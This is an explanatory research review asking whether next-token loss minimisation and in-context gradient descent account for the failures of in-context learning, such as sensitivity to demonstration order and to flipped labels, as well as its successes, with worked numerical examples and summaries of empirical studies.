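# Does loss minimisation explain the failures of in-context learning as well as its successes?

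## What does it mean to explain in-context learning as loss minimisation?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to get better at a task from information in its prompt, while its weights (the numerical settings that training produces) stay unchanged. Until about 2019, developers almost always had to train a model for each purpose before it was useful, according to *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025). With GPT-2 and its successors, a user could instead describe a task in the prompt, or give examples of it, and let the model continue. Brown and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, according to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), which lists translation, sentiment analysis and question answering among the tasks that models now handle this way.

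The table below shows three versions of a small sentiment task. A demonstration is a worked example, consisting of an input and its label. The last line is the query, whose label the model must supply.

| | Original | Reordered | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plot drags. → negative | A warm, funny film. → positive | The plot drags. → positive |
| 2 | A warm, funny film. → positive | Beautifully shot. → positive | A warm, funny film. → negative |
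| 3 | I walked out early. → negative | The plot drags. → negative | I walked out early. → positive |
| 4 | Beautifully shot. → positive | I walked out early. → negative | Beautifully shot. → negative |
| Query | I would watch it again. → | I would watch it again. → | I would watch it again. → |

A capable model completes the original prompt with "positive". The reordered prompt contains the same four demonstrations, so the answer should be the same, but the probability of "positive" can shift, sometimes enough to change the answer. In the flipped prompt, praise is consistently labelled "negative". Someone who relied only on the demonstrations would answer "negative", but a model may still answer "positive". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists both weaknesses among the known failures of in-context learning.

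### Prediction, loss and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the usual training goal as a choice of weights $w$ that maximises

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{i}\log p(a_i \mid a_{<i};\, w),$$

where $a$ runs over the training texts and $a_i$ is the token at position $i$. Turning the sign round and averaging gives the pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next token. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A model that gives the true token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 nats on it; at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. The same unit can express how strongly a model prefers one label to another. If "positive" has probability 0.8 and "negative" 0.2, the margin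 between them is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 nats.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent or one of its variants. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ might predict $wx$ for an input $x$ and train on two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), with half the mean squared error as its loss. At $w = 0$ the loss is 5 and its slope is −5. A step of size 0.1 moves $w$ to 0.5 and lowers the loss to about 2.81. The prediction for a new input of 3 moves from 0 to 1.5, closer to the right answer of 6. Because the slope is an average over both examples, their order doesn't affect the step.

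The weights stay fixed once training ends. A single run from prompt to prediction is called a forward pass. Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which carry a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A head scores how well the vector at one position matches those at others, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mixture of the matched vectors in those proportions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard kind of head, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a rule called the causal mask.

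Because of the mask, the order of the demonstrations can affect the answer. In the original prompt, "The plot drags" comes first, so the model processes it with no information about any other review. After reordering, it comes third, and its vectors can include information from the two favourable reviews before it. The mask alone does not determine which label becomes more likely, or by how much.

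### Two claims under one name

The phrase "in-context learning is loss minimisation" covers two claims about different losses. On the training-objective account, the ability arises as training changes the weights, because it lowers the pretraining loss. On the in-context gradient descent account, the forward pass itself lowers a loss on the demonstrations, step by step, without changing the weights.

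Riechers and colleagues state a strong form of the training-objective account. They write the expected loss on a text as a sum of terms, one per position, and argue that a model that predicts well at every position must generally become less uncertain as context accumulates. They hold that this follows for any architecture that succeeds at next-token prediction, including recurrent networks. However, they restrict the argument to prompts that resemble the training data and leave other prompts as an open question. That restriction matters for the sentiment prompt, because ordinary text seldom alternates strictly between reviews and labels. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* makes the same observation and gives it as the reason the origin of in-context learning is unclear.

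von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, put forward the other account as a hypothesis: when a transformer trains on sequence prediction, its forward pass builds an inner loss out of the data in the prompt and follows the gradient of that loss. In the one-weight example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) would stand in the prompt with 3 as the query. The shift from 0 to 1.5 would take place in the vectors that pass through the layers, while the transformer's own weights stayed where training had left them.

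The training-objective account can hold even if the model does no gradient descent in the forward pass. Suppose that each training text records the tosses of one of two equally common coins, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time. Before any toss, the best prediction is even odds, with an expected loss of 0.69 nats. After one toss, the coin that favours the observed side has a probability of 0.8, and the expected loss on the next toss falls to about 0.63. Over a long record it approaches 0.50. A model can achieve these losses by counting heads and tails and using Bayes' rule to work out how likely each coin is. Training to predict would then have produced learning from context without gradient descent in the forward pass.

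Gradient descent in the forward pass need not come from next-token training on text. Von Oswald and colleagues set the weights of a simplified attention layer by hand so that it performs one gradient step. Such a layer would fit the in-context gradient descent account without any training. When they trained similar networks, the weights came to match the construction, but they used regression problems and counted the loss only on the final answer, which they note differs from usual sequence training. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the hypothesis that pretraining on natural data produces weights that carry out gradient descent from the hypothesis that such weights exist. They argue that evidence for the second does not establish the first. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) makes a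 similar point about a more ambitious construction, in which one transformer trains a smaller one inside its forward pass, and reports no known indication that this happens in real-world models.

Both accounts can also be true of the same network. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proves that, under assumptions about the data and the structure of the starting weights, minimising the training loss leads a simple linear transformer to perform one step of gradient descent on an inner objective. Evidence for one account is therefore not evidence against the other, and a failure that counts against one may not count against the other.

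### Definitions that use loss, and one that does not

A loss-based explanation is appealing partly because some researchers define in-context learning in terms of loss. Olsson and colleagues measure it with an in-context learning score, the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A negative score means that later tokens are easier to predict. (They sometimes reverse the subtraction when reporting results, so that more learning gives a larger positive number.) They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The language and type of a text are already clear by the 50th token, so the score leaves out the easiest gains from context.

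In the models Olsson and colleagues trained, the improvement in loss from the 50th token to the 500th was under 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. An improvement of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the true token is about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. The final improvement was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens, which the score excludes. Olsson and colleagues add that the same reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so equal scores need not mean equal ability.

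Lampinen and colleagues go wider. They propose that any sequence task in which context non-trivially reduces loss elicits a kind of in-context learning. Their test compares two ideal predictors. One has the whole sequence so far, $o_1,\dots,o_t$; the other has only the current observation $o_t$ and its position $t$. Context matters when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t)\big)\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi^*(o_t,t)\big)\right],$$

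where $\pi^*$ is the best possible rule given that information and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Including the position rules out trivial cases, such as a sequence that never varies. Under this definition, a network that stores an item and reproduces it after a delay shows a minimal form of in-context learning. So does one that picks a plural verb to agree with a plural noun several words back.

Most researchers use the much narrower few-shot sense, which goes back to Brown and colleagues. In this sense, the prompt contains demonstrations of a task, and the model must complete a new instance. Lampinen and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the relation between input and label is parallel across demonstrations. The weaknesses in the opening table concern in-context learning in this sense, since ordinary prose has no demonstrations to rearrange or labels to flip.

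Experiments can partly show how much the choice of definition matters. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected attention heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, replacing each head's output with its average. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt, and the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. Disabling one group of heads sharply lowered few-shot accuracy. A second group, the induction heads, copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Disabling them had little effect on accuracy once the experimenters spared the heads that belonged to both groups. In all but the smallest models, disabling induction heads reduced the loss difference more than disabling the first group did, though by a smaller margin in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt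 conclude that the two measures capture "two very different things".

Their result weakens any quick inference from in-context learning in the broad sense to in-context learning in the narrow sense. If in-context learning is defined as a fall in loss with context, the claim that training on loss produces it is nearly true by definition. Lampinen and colleagues concede that their usage may seem to rob the term of meaning, and they warn that no generalisable form of the ability is guaranteed. A model that only counts short runs of words will adapt somewhat to context, but nobody would expect it to label film reviews from four demonstrations.

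### Objective, algorithm and mechanism

An explanation of in-context learning can address any of three levels: the objective, the algorithm or the mechanism. An explanation of the objective describes what training rewards and hence what an ideal predictor would do. Riechers and colleagues argue at this level. An explanation of the algorithm describes the procedure the model uses to get from prompt to answer, which von Oswald and colleagues propose is gradient descent. An explanation of the mechanism identifies the attention heads and other components that carry out the procedure. Olsson and colleagues looked for these components when they studied induction heads.

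The levels constrain one another only loosely, because several algorithms may reach the same loss and several arrangements of heads may carry out the same algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues allow for this when they say the method they propose may be one of many behind in-context learning.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) frames the dispute as between two theories of how in-context learning works. On the first, in-context learning is a collection of pattern-matching heuristics, acquired in training and closely tied to the training data, and the prompt mainly picks out a task the model already knows. On the second, called learned optimisation or "mesa-optimisation", training produces a network that runs its own optimisation procedure, with its own objective, on whatever the prompt contains. In-context gradient descent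 is the best-known version of this second theory.

Anwar and colleagues found gaps in both kinds of theory. The pattern-matching theories covered learning from demonstrations but not from interactive feedback, and they left it unclear how a model could learn a novel task. The evidence for learned optimisation came from controlled experiments on simple problems, and even for linear regression researchers disagreed about which algorithm the transformer runs. The training-objective account is compatible with either view of the algorithm, because a store of patterns and a general-purpose learner can each lower the pretraining loss. Confirming that training on loss produces the ability would therefore not settle which view is right.

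### What it takes to explain a failure

An explanation of a failure should predict its direction, its size and the conditions under which it disappears. "The order of the examples matters" describes a failure without predicting any of these.

Suppose that the margin in favour of "positive" is 1.39 nats on the original prompt, and that after reordering the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a margin of 0.41 nats. Reordering has then reduced the margin by 0.98 nats. An adequate account would have predicted beforehand that moving the two negative demonstrations to the end favours "negative", and that the shift would be closer to 1 nat than to 0.01. It would also identify a change that removes the effect. If the causal mask is responsible, the effect should vanish in a model whose demonstrations can all attend to one another. If the model has learned from its training text that later material is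 more informative, then training on sequences whose order carries no information should remove the effect, whether or not the model has a causal mask.

Some explanations of the successes already meet this demanding standard. Riechers and colleagues calculated how the loss should fall with each further token for several artificial data sources, then trained transformers and found that the measured curves converged on the calculated ones. They also predicted that, with repeated tosses of a single biased coin, earlier tosses would not help a model that already knows the bias.

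Shen and colleagues applied a similar test to a failure of in-context learning, its sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations. They argue that any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must respond to a change of order exactly as in-context learning does. Gradient descent on the average loss over all the demonstrations gives the same result whatever their order. But when they gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, eight demonstrations of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied with the order. The probabilities varied more than when the researchers instead trained the model on the same demonstrations, even with variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. This is strong evidence against an exact equivalence with averaged gradient descent. It leaves room for some other procedure that works through the demonstrations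 in sequence, provided that someone can say how large its order effect should be.

By the same measure, Lampinen and colleagues' remarks on failures are starting points. They suggest that a model may ignore flipped labels because other things it has learned interfere, such as an ordinary association between a label and a task. They also suggest that order may affect the answer because order and formatting helped to predict the type of text during training. Both ideas are plausible, but they don't give the size of either effect.

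An experiment could test the interference idea by using labels with no prior link to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". If the ordinary meaning of "positive" conflicts with the flipped demonstrations, the model should do better with these arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. If the model instead fits a fresh mapping to the demonstrations, it should do equally well with both, unless the fitting starts from a point that already favours the ordinary meaning.

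## How much does the order of examples change the answer?

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) reported that on tasks such as sentiment and news classification, some orders brought a model close to the best published accuracy while others left it near chance. An order that suited one model often failed with another, so the effect depends on how a particular model processes the demonstrations as well as on the demonstrations themselves.

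### Recency bias and calibration

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases in the model's output. Recency bias favours the labels that appear last in the prompt, majority-label bias favours the label that is most frequent among the demonstrations, and common-token bias favours labels that are common words in the training text.

Only recency bias depends on order, but majority-label bias and common-token bias affect how much it harms accuracy. In the sentiment prompt, each label appears twice, so majority-label bias has no effect. Moving the two negative reviews to the end should lower the margin for "positive". A shift of half a nat leaves the answer unchanged if the margin starts at 1.39 nats, but reverses it if common-token bias has already cut the margin to 0.3 nats.

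Contextual calibration estimates the bias of a prompt and removes it. The user replaces the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities. An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. To correct for the bias, the user divides the probabilities for the real query by those for "N/A", then rescales them to add up to one. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the log-odds for "N/A" from the log-odds for the real query.

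Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for the input "N/A" in the original sentiment prompt, but only 0.27 in the reordered one, a margin of −0.99 nats. Subtracting that from the reordered query's margin of 0.41 gives 1.40, almost exactly the original 1.39. Calibration works this well only if reordering shifts the margin by the same amount for every query, including "N/A".

A recent test casts doubt on that assumption. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tried contextual calibration on a benchmark that replaces facts with random strings, so that a model can get the answers only from the demonstrations. On Duplication Check, a true-or-false task, calibration lowered accuracy from 69% to 60% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 73% to 60% for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the losses to overcorrection. The test didn't measure how much accuracy varied across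 orders, so calibration may still have reduced order sensitivity. But it shows that a model's response to an empty input can be a poor guide to its bias on real queries.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested DEmO, which they describe as processing each demonstration separately and combining the resulting shifts in the label probabilities. Order cannot matter under such a procedure. On a format-recognition task, DEmO raised the accuracy of Gemma 2-2B from 7% to 85%, but Llama 3.1-8B rose only from 7% to 16% and Qwen3-4B stayed at 17%. On Duplication Check, Qwen3-4B lost five points. Gemma's large gain may not be due to order alone, because a small model may also process a long run of demonstrations poorly, whatever their order.

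### Order compared with the choice of examples

Prompt designers have usually worried more about which demonstrations to include than about how to arrange them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether that priority is justified. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and arranged each set in ten orders, which gives a grid of 100 prompts. Every prompt faced the same 500 test questions. Let $u_i$ be the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of set $i$, and $v_j$ the standard deviation across the ten sets when all of them stand in order $j$. Then

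$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{10}}{10},$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_{10}}{10}.$$

The first formula holds the set fixed and varies the order, while the second holds the order fixed and varies the set.

The second formula requires a way to put two different sets of examples in the same order. Li and colleagues therefore gave every set a default arrangement. They grouped classification examples by label, with both the labels and the examples within each label in alphabetical order. An order is then a fixed rule for shuffling the default arrangement. If every label appears equally often, the same rule produces the same sequence of labels in every set, so any effect of that sequence, including recency bias, counts towards order sensitivity and not selection sensitivity.

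The table gives results for six of the fifteen models, averaged over seven datasets. Both sensitivities are in percentage points of accuracy, and the ratio is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity.

| Model | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
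| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Across all models and datasets, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 points and selection sensitivity 2.25, about 14% higher. For GPT-5 Nano, a small member of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, order mattered more than the choice of examples. Selection sensitivity exceeded order sensitivity by about 9% on average on classification and by 46% on mathematical problems, where the model writes out an answer.

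Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more stable. That holds within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, but Llama 3 8B was more sensitive to order than the 1B and 3B Llama models. GPT-5 Nano was slightly more sensitive than the smallest Qwen model.

The effect of example order varies far more across individual datasets than the averages do. For Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation across orders was 1.0 point on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, and 8.8 points on DBPedia, which sorts entries into 14 categories. For Gemma-3 27B, it was below one point on five datasets but 5.3 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A model's average order sensitivity can therefore depend heavily on a single dataset.

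### Why small averages can hide large gaps

An average standard deviation of two points seems hard to reconcile with the collapse to near chance that Lu and colleagues reported. Part of the explanation is that a standard deviation measures the typical departure from the mean, whereas the early reports compared extremes. If accuracy across orders followed a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst orders would average about 3.1 standard deviations for ten random orders and about 5.2 for 128. A standard deviation of two points would then mean gaps of about 6 and 10 points, and a standard deviation of four points would mean gaps of about 12 and 21.

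Averaging the standard deviation over demonstration sets hides even more of the effect of order. Suppose that for nine of ten sets, accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across orders. With the tenth set, nine orders give 90% accuracy and one gives 60%, for a standard deviation of nine points. The average over all ten sets is only 1.8 points, even though one order of the tenth set lowers accuracy by 30 points.

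In a second experiment, Li and colleagues sampled 128 orders of the examples and compared the average accuracy with the best. On DBPedia, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.4% and reached 80.0% with the best order. Llama 3.1-8B averaged 32.6% and reached 64.3%, a difference of almost 32 points, and the gap between its best and worst orders must be larger. However, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama averaged 63.9% on the same task, so the larger model's low average is probably not due to weaker knowledge. The larger model may have failed to produce the label in the expected form, which could also account for some of the measured order sensitivity.

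The experiment also shows that a good order works for more than one query. Li and colleagues chose the order that scored best on a separate development set, then applied it to the test questions. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to recover over 98% of the accuracy of the best order, which they identified afterwards from the test answers. Part of the effect of order is therefore systematic, since independent noise on each query would not carry over from one set of questions to another. An explanation should be able to predict that part.

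The good orders did not carry over between datasets. The order that worked best on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, averaged 14.5% accuracy on the harder MATH problems, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for the best MATH order. Transfer from MATH to GSM8K was no more successful. But this is weak evidence against a general principle of good ordering. The default arrangement was alphabetical, so transferring an order meant applying a rule such as "put the alphabetically third problem first", which is unrelated to difficulty or content.

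In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) wanted to predict which demonstrations help a model, and checked whether they could ignore order. They tested Qwen3-8B with four demonstrations on sentiment classification and on tracking coin flips. The standard deviation of the loss across random orders was about 11% of its mean, which they describe as relatively minor. They accept that order matters much more for mathematics with worked solutions.

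The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues don't clearly conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B made errors on 22.6% of the DBPedia questions, with a standard deviation across orders of 1.2 points, or about 5% of the error rate. Loss and error rate are different quantities, but the effect that Zhang and colleagues call minor is no smaller in relative terms than this one, which contributed to Li and colleagues' opposite conclusion. The average loss can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if a new order raises the loss by half a nat on half of the queries and lowers it by half a nat on the rest.

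### Moving the whole block

Accuracy can hide changes in the same way, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) therefore measured both accuracy and the share of answers that changed. They kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved them as a block to different places in a chat prompt. The block went at the start or end of the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), or before or after the question in the user message. They tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AG News, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the answers.

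On MMLU, the models averaged 34% without demonstrations, about 69% with the block of demonstrations in any of the three positions before the question, and 45% with the block after it. Only the position after the question differed significantly from the others. On this task, the evidence supports putting the demonstrations before the question, but not the general advantage for early placement that Cobbina and Zhou describe. Putting them before the question is not always better, since with Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, the share of improved answers rose from 21.5% with the block at the start of the system prompt to 88% with the block after the question.

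When the demonstrations come after the question, the causal mask prevents the question's tokens from attending to them, and the question no longer comes immediately before the answer. Either change could explain the drop on MMLU, so the drop is not a simple extension of the effect of shuffling demonstrations within the block.

An advantage for early blocks doesn't contradict recency bias either, because recency bias concerns the labels nearest the end. But the direction of the label effect is less settled than the term suggests. *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Cobbina and Zhou cite, found that the model favoured labels listed earlier in the prompt. Li and colleagues summarise Zhao and colleagues as blaming too much reliance on early examples, although recency bias refers to late ones. Li and colleagues' own measurements can't settle the direction, because they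 show how much accuracy varies, not which label the model predicts more often.

### What happens with many demonstrations

Models can now read prompts with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that order matters less for classification as the number of demonstrations grows, and it reports the same finding from Bertsch and colleagues (2025) and Baek and colleagues (2025).

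A simple recency bias, in which the last few labels always shift the margin by the same amount, would not by itself produce this decline, because a random shuffle still varies the last labels however many demonstrations come before them. Either the shift shrinks as demonstrations are added, or the margins grow so that the same shift changes fewer answers. Measuring the margins in nats could distinguish these possibilities, which accuracy figures cannot do.

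Chung and colleagues report the opposite trend on reasoning tasks. Their demonstrations included worked solutions (chains of thought) to problems in geometry and number theory. They arranged each set in five random orders and found that the standard deviation of accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations for both Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, which generates its own reasoning before it answers.

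A repeat with newly sampled demonstrations gave more mixed results. The table shows the standard deviation across five orderings, in percentage points, with 16 demonstrations and with the largest number tested (128 for number theory, 90 for geometry). The solutions came from either the dataset or the model.

| Model and task | Dataset solutions, 16 → most | Model's own solutions, 16 → most |
|---|---|---|
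| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 → 0.76 | 1.28 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 → 1.42 | 0.79 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 → 1.58 | 1.19 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 → 6.29 | 0.72 → 1.16 |

The spread grew for three of the four models with dataset solutions, but shrank for three of the four with solutions the models wrote themselves. Judging by the table, growth seems to depend on who wrote the solutions, although Chung and colleagues say the repeat confirms the original trends. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Even the rise from 0.83 to 1.58 could plausibly be due to chance, since the ratio of the variances is 3.6 and a conventional test would require more than 6.

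Chung and colleagues attribute the effect of order to how smoothly the content changes from one demonstration to the next. They represent each demonstration's content as a vector, so an order traces a path through the vector space, and sharper turns in the path mean a less smooth order. In random orders of 128 demonstrations, sharper turns went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. They then compared two orders of the same demonstrations. Both kept similar examples close together, but one had gentle turns and the other had sharp ones. The smoother order did better in all 16 comparisons, across two models, two tasks and four prompt lengths.

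This is better evidence than the correlation, because the experimenters chose the orders themselves. It also offers an explanation of order effects that doesn't involve labels. But it fits poorly with the claim that order matters more as the number of demonstrations grows. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the advantage of the smooth order in geometry fell from 7.7 points with 16 demonstrations to 0.6 with 128. For Qwen3-14B in number theory, it fell from 6.1 points to 0.9. The other two combinations of model and task showed some increase.

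Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the most recent model in any of these experiments, on deliberately constructed orders. The results show that order can still affect a capable reasoning model, but they don't measure the spread across random orders, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for smaller models.

### The patterns to be explained

An account of in-context learning would have to fit four patterns, though the evidence for them differs in strength.

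1. Recency: labels near the end of the prompt gain probability. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and the later studies of random orders measured the spread in accuracy without recording which label gained.
2. Dependence on model and task: the standard deviation across orders can be one point for a model on one dataset and nearly nine on another. A good order for one model may be a poor one for the next.
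3. Shrinkage with number: on classification tasks, order matters less as demonstrations accumulate.
4. Growth on reasoning tasks: with worked solutions taken from a dataset, the spread across orders often increases with the number of demonstrations. This is the least secure of the four, since it rests on five orders per condition and mostly reverses when the model writes the solutions.

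## Why does minimising next-token loss produce in-context learning?

The training-objective account must explain why in-context learning succeeds before we can ask what it implies about reordered examples or flipped labels. Riechers and colleagues give the strongest form of this account, a short derivation from the definition of the loss that does not use attention or any other part of a transformer.

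### From the total loss to the loss at each position

Let $Q$ be the true distribution of training texts and $P_\theta$ the distribution the model assigns to them with weights $\theta$. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the expected loss on a text of $L$ tokens splits into one term per position:

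$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(X_1,\dots,X_L)\right]=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell, \qquad c_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(X_\ell \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\ell-1})\right].$$

Each term $c_\ell$ is at least the conditional entropy $h_\ell$, which is the average loss at position $\ell$ when predicting with the true distribution $Q$. Some loss can remain even then because the earlier tokens don't always determine the next one. The two are equal only when the model's probabilities at that position match the true ones in every context that occurs. A model that matches $Q$ achieves this at every position, so the lowest possible total loss is the sum of the $h_\ell$. Any model that attains this total must therefore predict as well as possible at every position, including the late ones.

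It remains to compare the floors with one another. A source is stationary if its statistics are the same wherever in a text one starts to read. For such a source,

$$h_6 = H(X_6 \mid X_1,\dots,X_5) \leq H(X_6 \mid X_2,\dots,X_5) = H(X_5 \mid X_1,\dots,X_4) = h_5.$$

The inequality holds because an ideal predictor can always ignore an extra token. The equality after it holds because, in a stationary source, predicting a token from the four before it is the same problem at position 6 as at position 5. The same reasoning works at any position, so the expected loss of a model at the minimum never rises with more context, and it falls wherever the extra context carries new information.

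Ordinary text is only roughly stationary. If every text opened with "Once upon a time", the loss would be zero on the first four words and higher on the fifth. Context would still help predict the fifth word, compared with guessing it from its position alone, despite the higher loss.

How quickly predictions improve with context depends on the source, as Riechers and colleagues' experiments with artificial sources show. In a random string of 0s and 1s that never has two 1s in a row, context beyond one token doesn't improve predictions. In another source, the limit is five tokens. If 1s come only in even-length runs, the uncertainty that more context could remove shrinks exponentially as the context grows, but never reaches zero.

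### Why identifying the source looks like learning

These strings all come from a single source, and a model that adapts to them does little that a user would call learning. In other collections, each document comes entirely from one of several sources, such as recipes or court judgments. These data are non-ergodic, which means that one document, however long, does not have the same statistics as the whole collection. The model therefore has to infer the source from the context.

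The effect is clearer if the two equally common coins in the earlier example have stronger biases, with one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The expected loss on the first toss is still 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the more convenient unit here. After one head, the probability that the coin is the heads-biased one is 0.9, so the model predicts another head with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On documents like those in training, the average loss on the second toss is therefore 0.68 bits.

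If the same model is given the record of a fair coin, it still assigns probability 0.82 to a repeat after the first toss. A repeat happens only half the time, so the average loss on the second toss is 1.38 bits, and context has made the prediction worse. More tosses don't help, because the model assigns ever higher probability to one or the other of its two coins.

Riechers and colleagues report a similar-looking fair-coin experiment, but their training sources included the fair coin. They trained on an odd number $N$ of equally likely coins, with coin $n$ landing heads with probability $n/(N+1)$, so the middle coin is always fair. With three coins, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The table compares the two cases, using their formula for the limit of very many coins in the last column. All losses are in bits.

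| Toss | Two-coin model, training coins | Two-coin model, fair coin | Many-coin model, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 0.47 | 1.74 | 1.00 |

The many-coin model's loss rises at first, even though the fair coin was among its training coins, and falls once there are enough tosses to identify the coin. After one head, most of the coins that could have produced it favour heads, so the model gives heads a higher probability than tails. This is the best prediction on average over the training coins, but it is wrong for the fair coin. The guarantee that loss falls with context therefore applies only to the average over all training sources, and loss can rise for an individual source. Riechers and colleagues conclude more generally that performance on any one task depends on all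 the other tasks in the training data.

The many-coin case also blurs the line between recognising something known and learning something new. With two coins, the model plainly chooses between stored alternatives. In the limit of many coins, the ideal prediction after $k$ heads in $\ell$ tosses is $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$, so seven heads in ten tosses give a probability of 0.67 for the next head. Anyone watching the outputs would say that the model had estimated the bias from the data. The uncertainty that further tosses could still remove is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats, or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and half as much after 200. In the experiments, transformers trained on many coins followed this curve. (Only the numbers of heads and tails enter the formula. Whether an ideal predictor of text should be equally indifferent to order is a separate question.)

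### Names, recurrent networks and unfamiliar contexts

Another of their experiments uses artificial texts that are closer to language. Half mention "Mr. Wonka" and half "Mr. Dursley", scattered among filler words. An ideal predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the first name in a text and zero on later names, because each text uses only one name. An induction head can predict the later names by copying the name from its earlier appearance. During training, the transformer's loss showed the same abrupt drop that Olsson and colleagues had associated with the formation of induction heads.

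A recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size summary forward, ended with nearly the same loss at every position. It also went through an abrupt drop, although it has no attention heads and so cannot form induction heads. This supports the claim that the improvement comes from the objective, and is a reason not to treat induction heads as the only possible cause.

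Even on the simple data in the coin experiments, the transformers failed to fit the first few positions unless each sequence opened with a special start token. Riechers and colleagues suggest that the token gives attention heads somewhere harmless to attend when there is little context.

The derivation is also limited in principle, because the loss determines what an ideal model does only in contexts that the training sources can produce. A series of fair-coin tosses is such a context for the two-coin model, because either training coin could have produced it, so one can calculate the damage exactly. For a context that no training source could produce, Riechers and colleagues can give only the lowest loss any model could achieve, with no upper limit on how badly a particular model might do.

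### Which training data favour the use of context

Since the gain from context depends on the data, experimenters can test the account by changing the data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. A character normally kept one label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or copy it from an earlier appearance in the sequence. The test used two characters that the model had not seen in training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the model could only copy.

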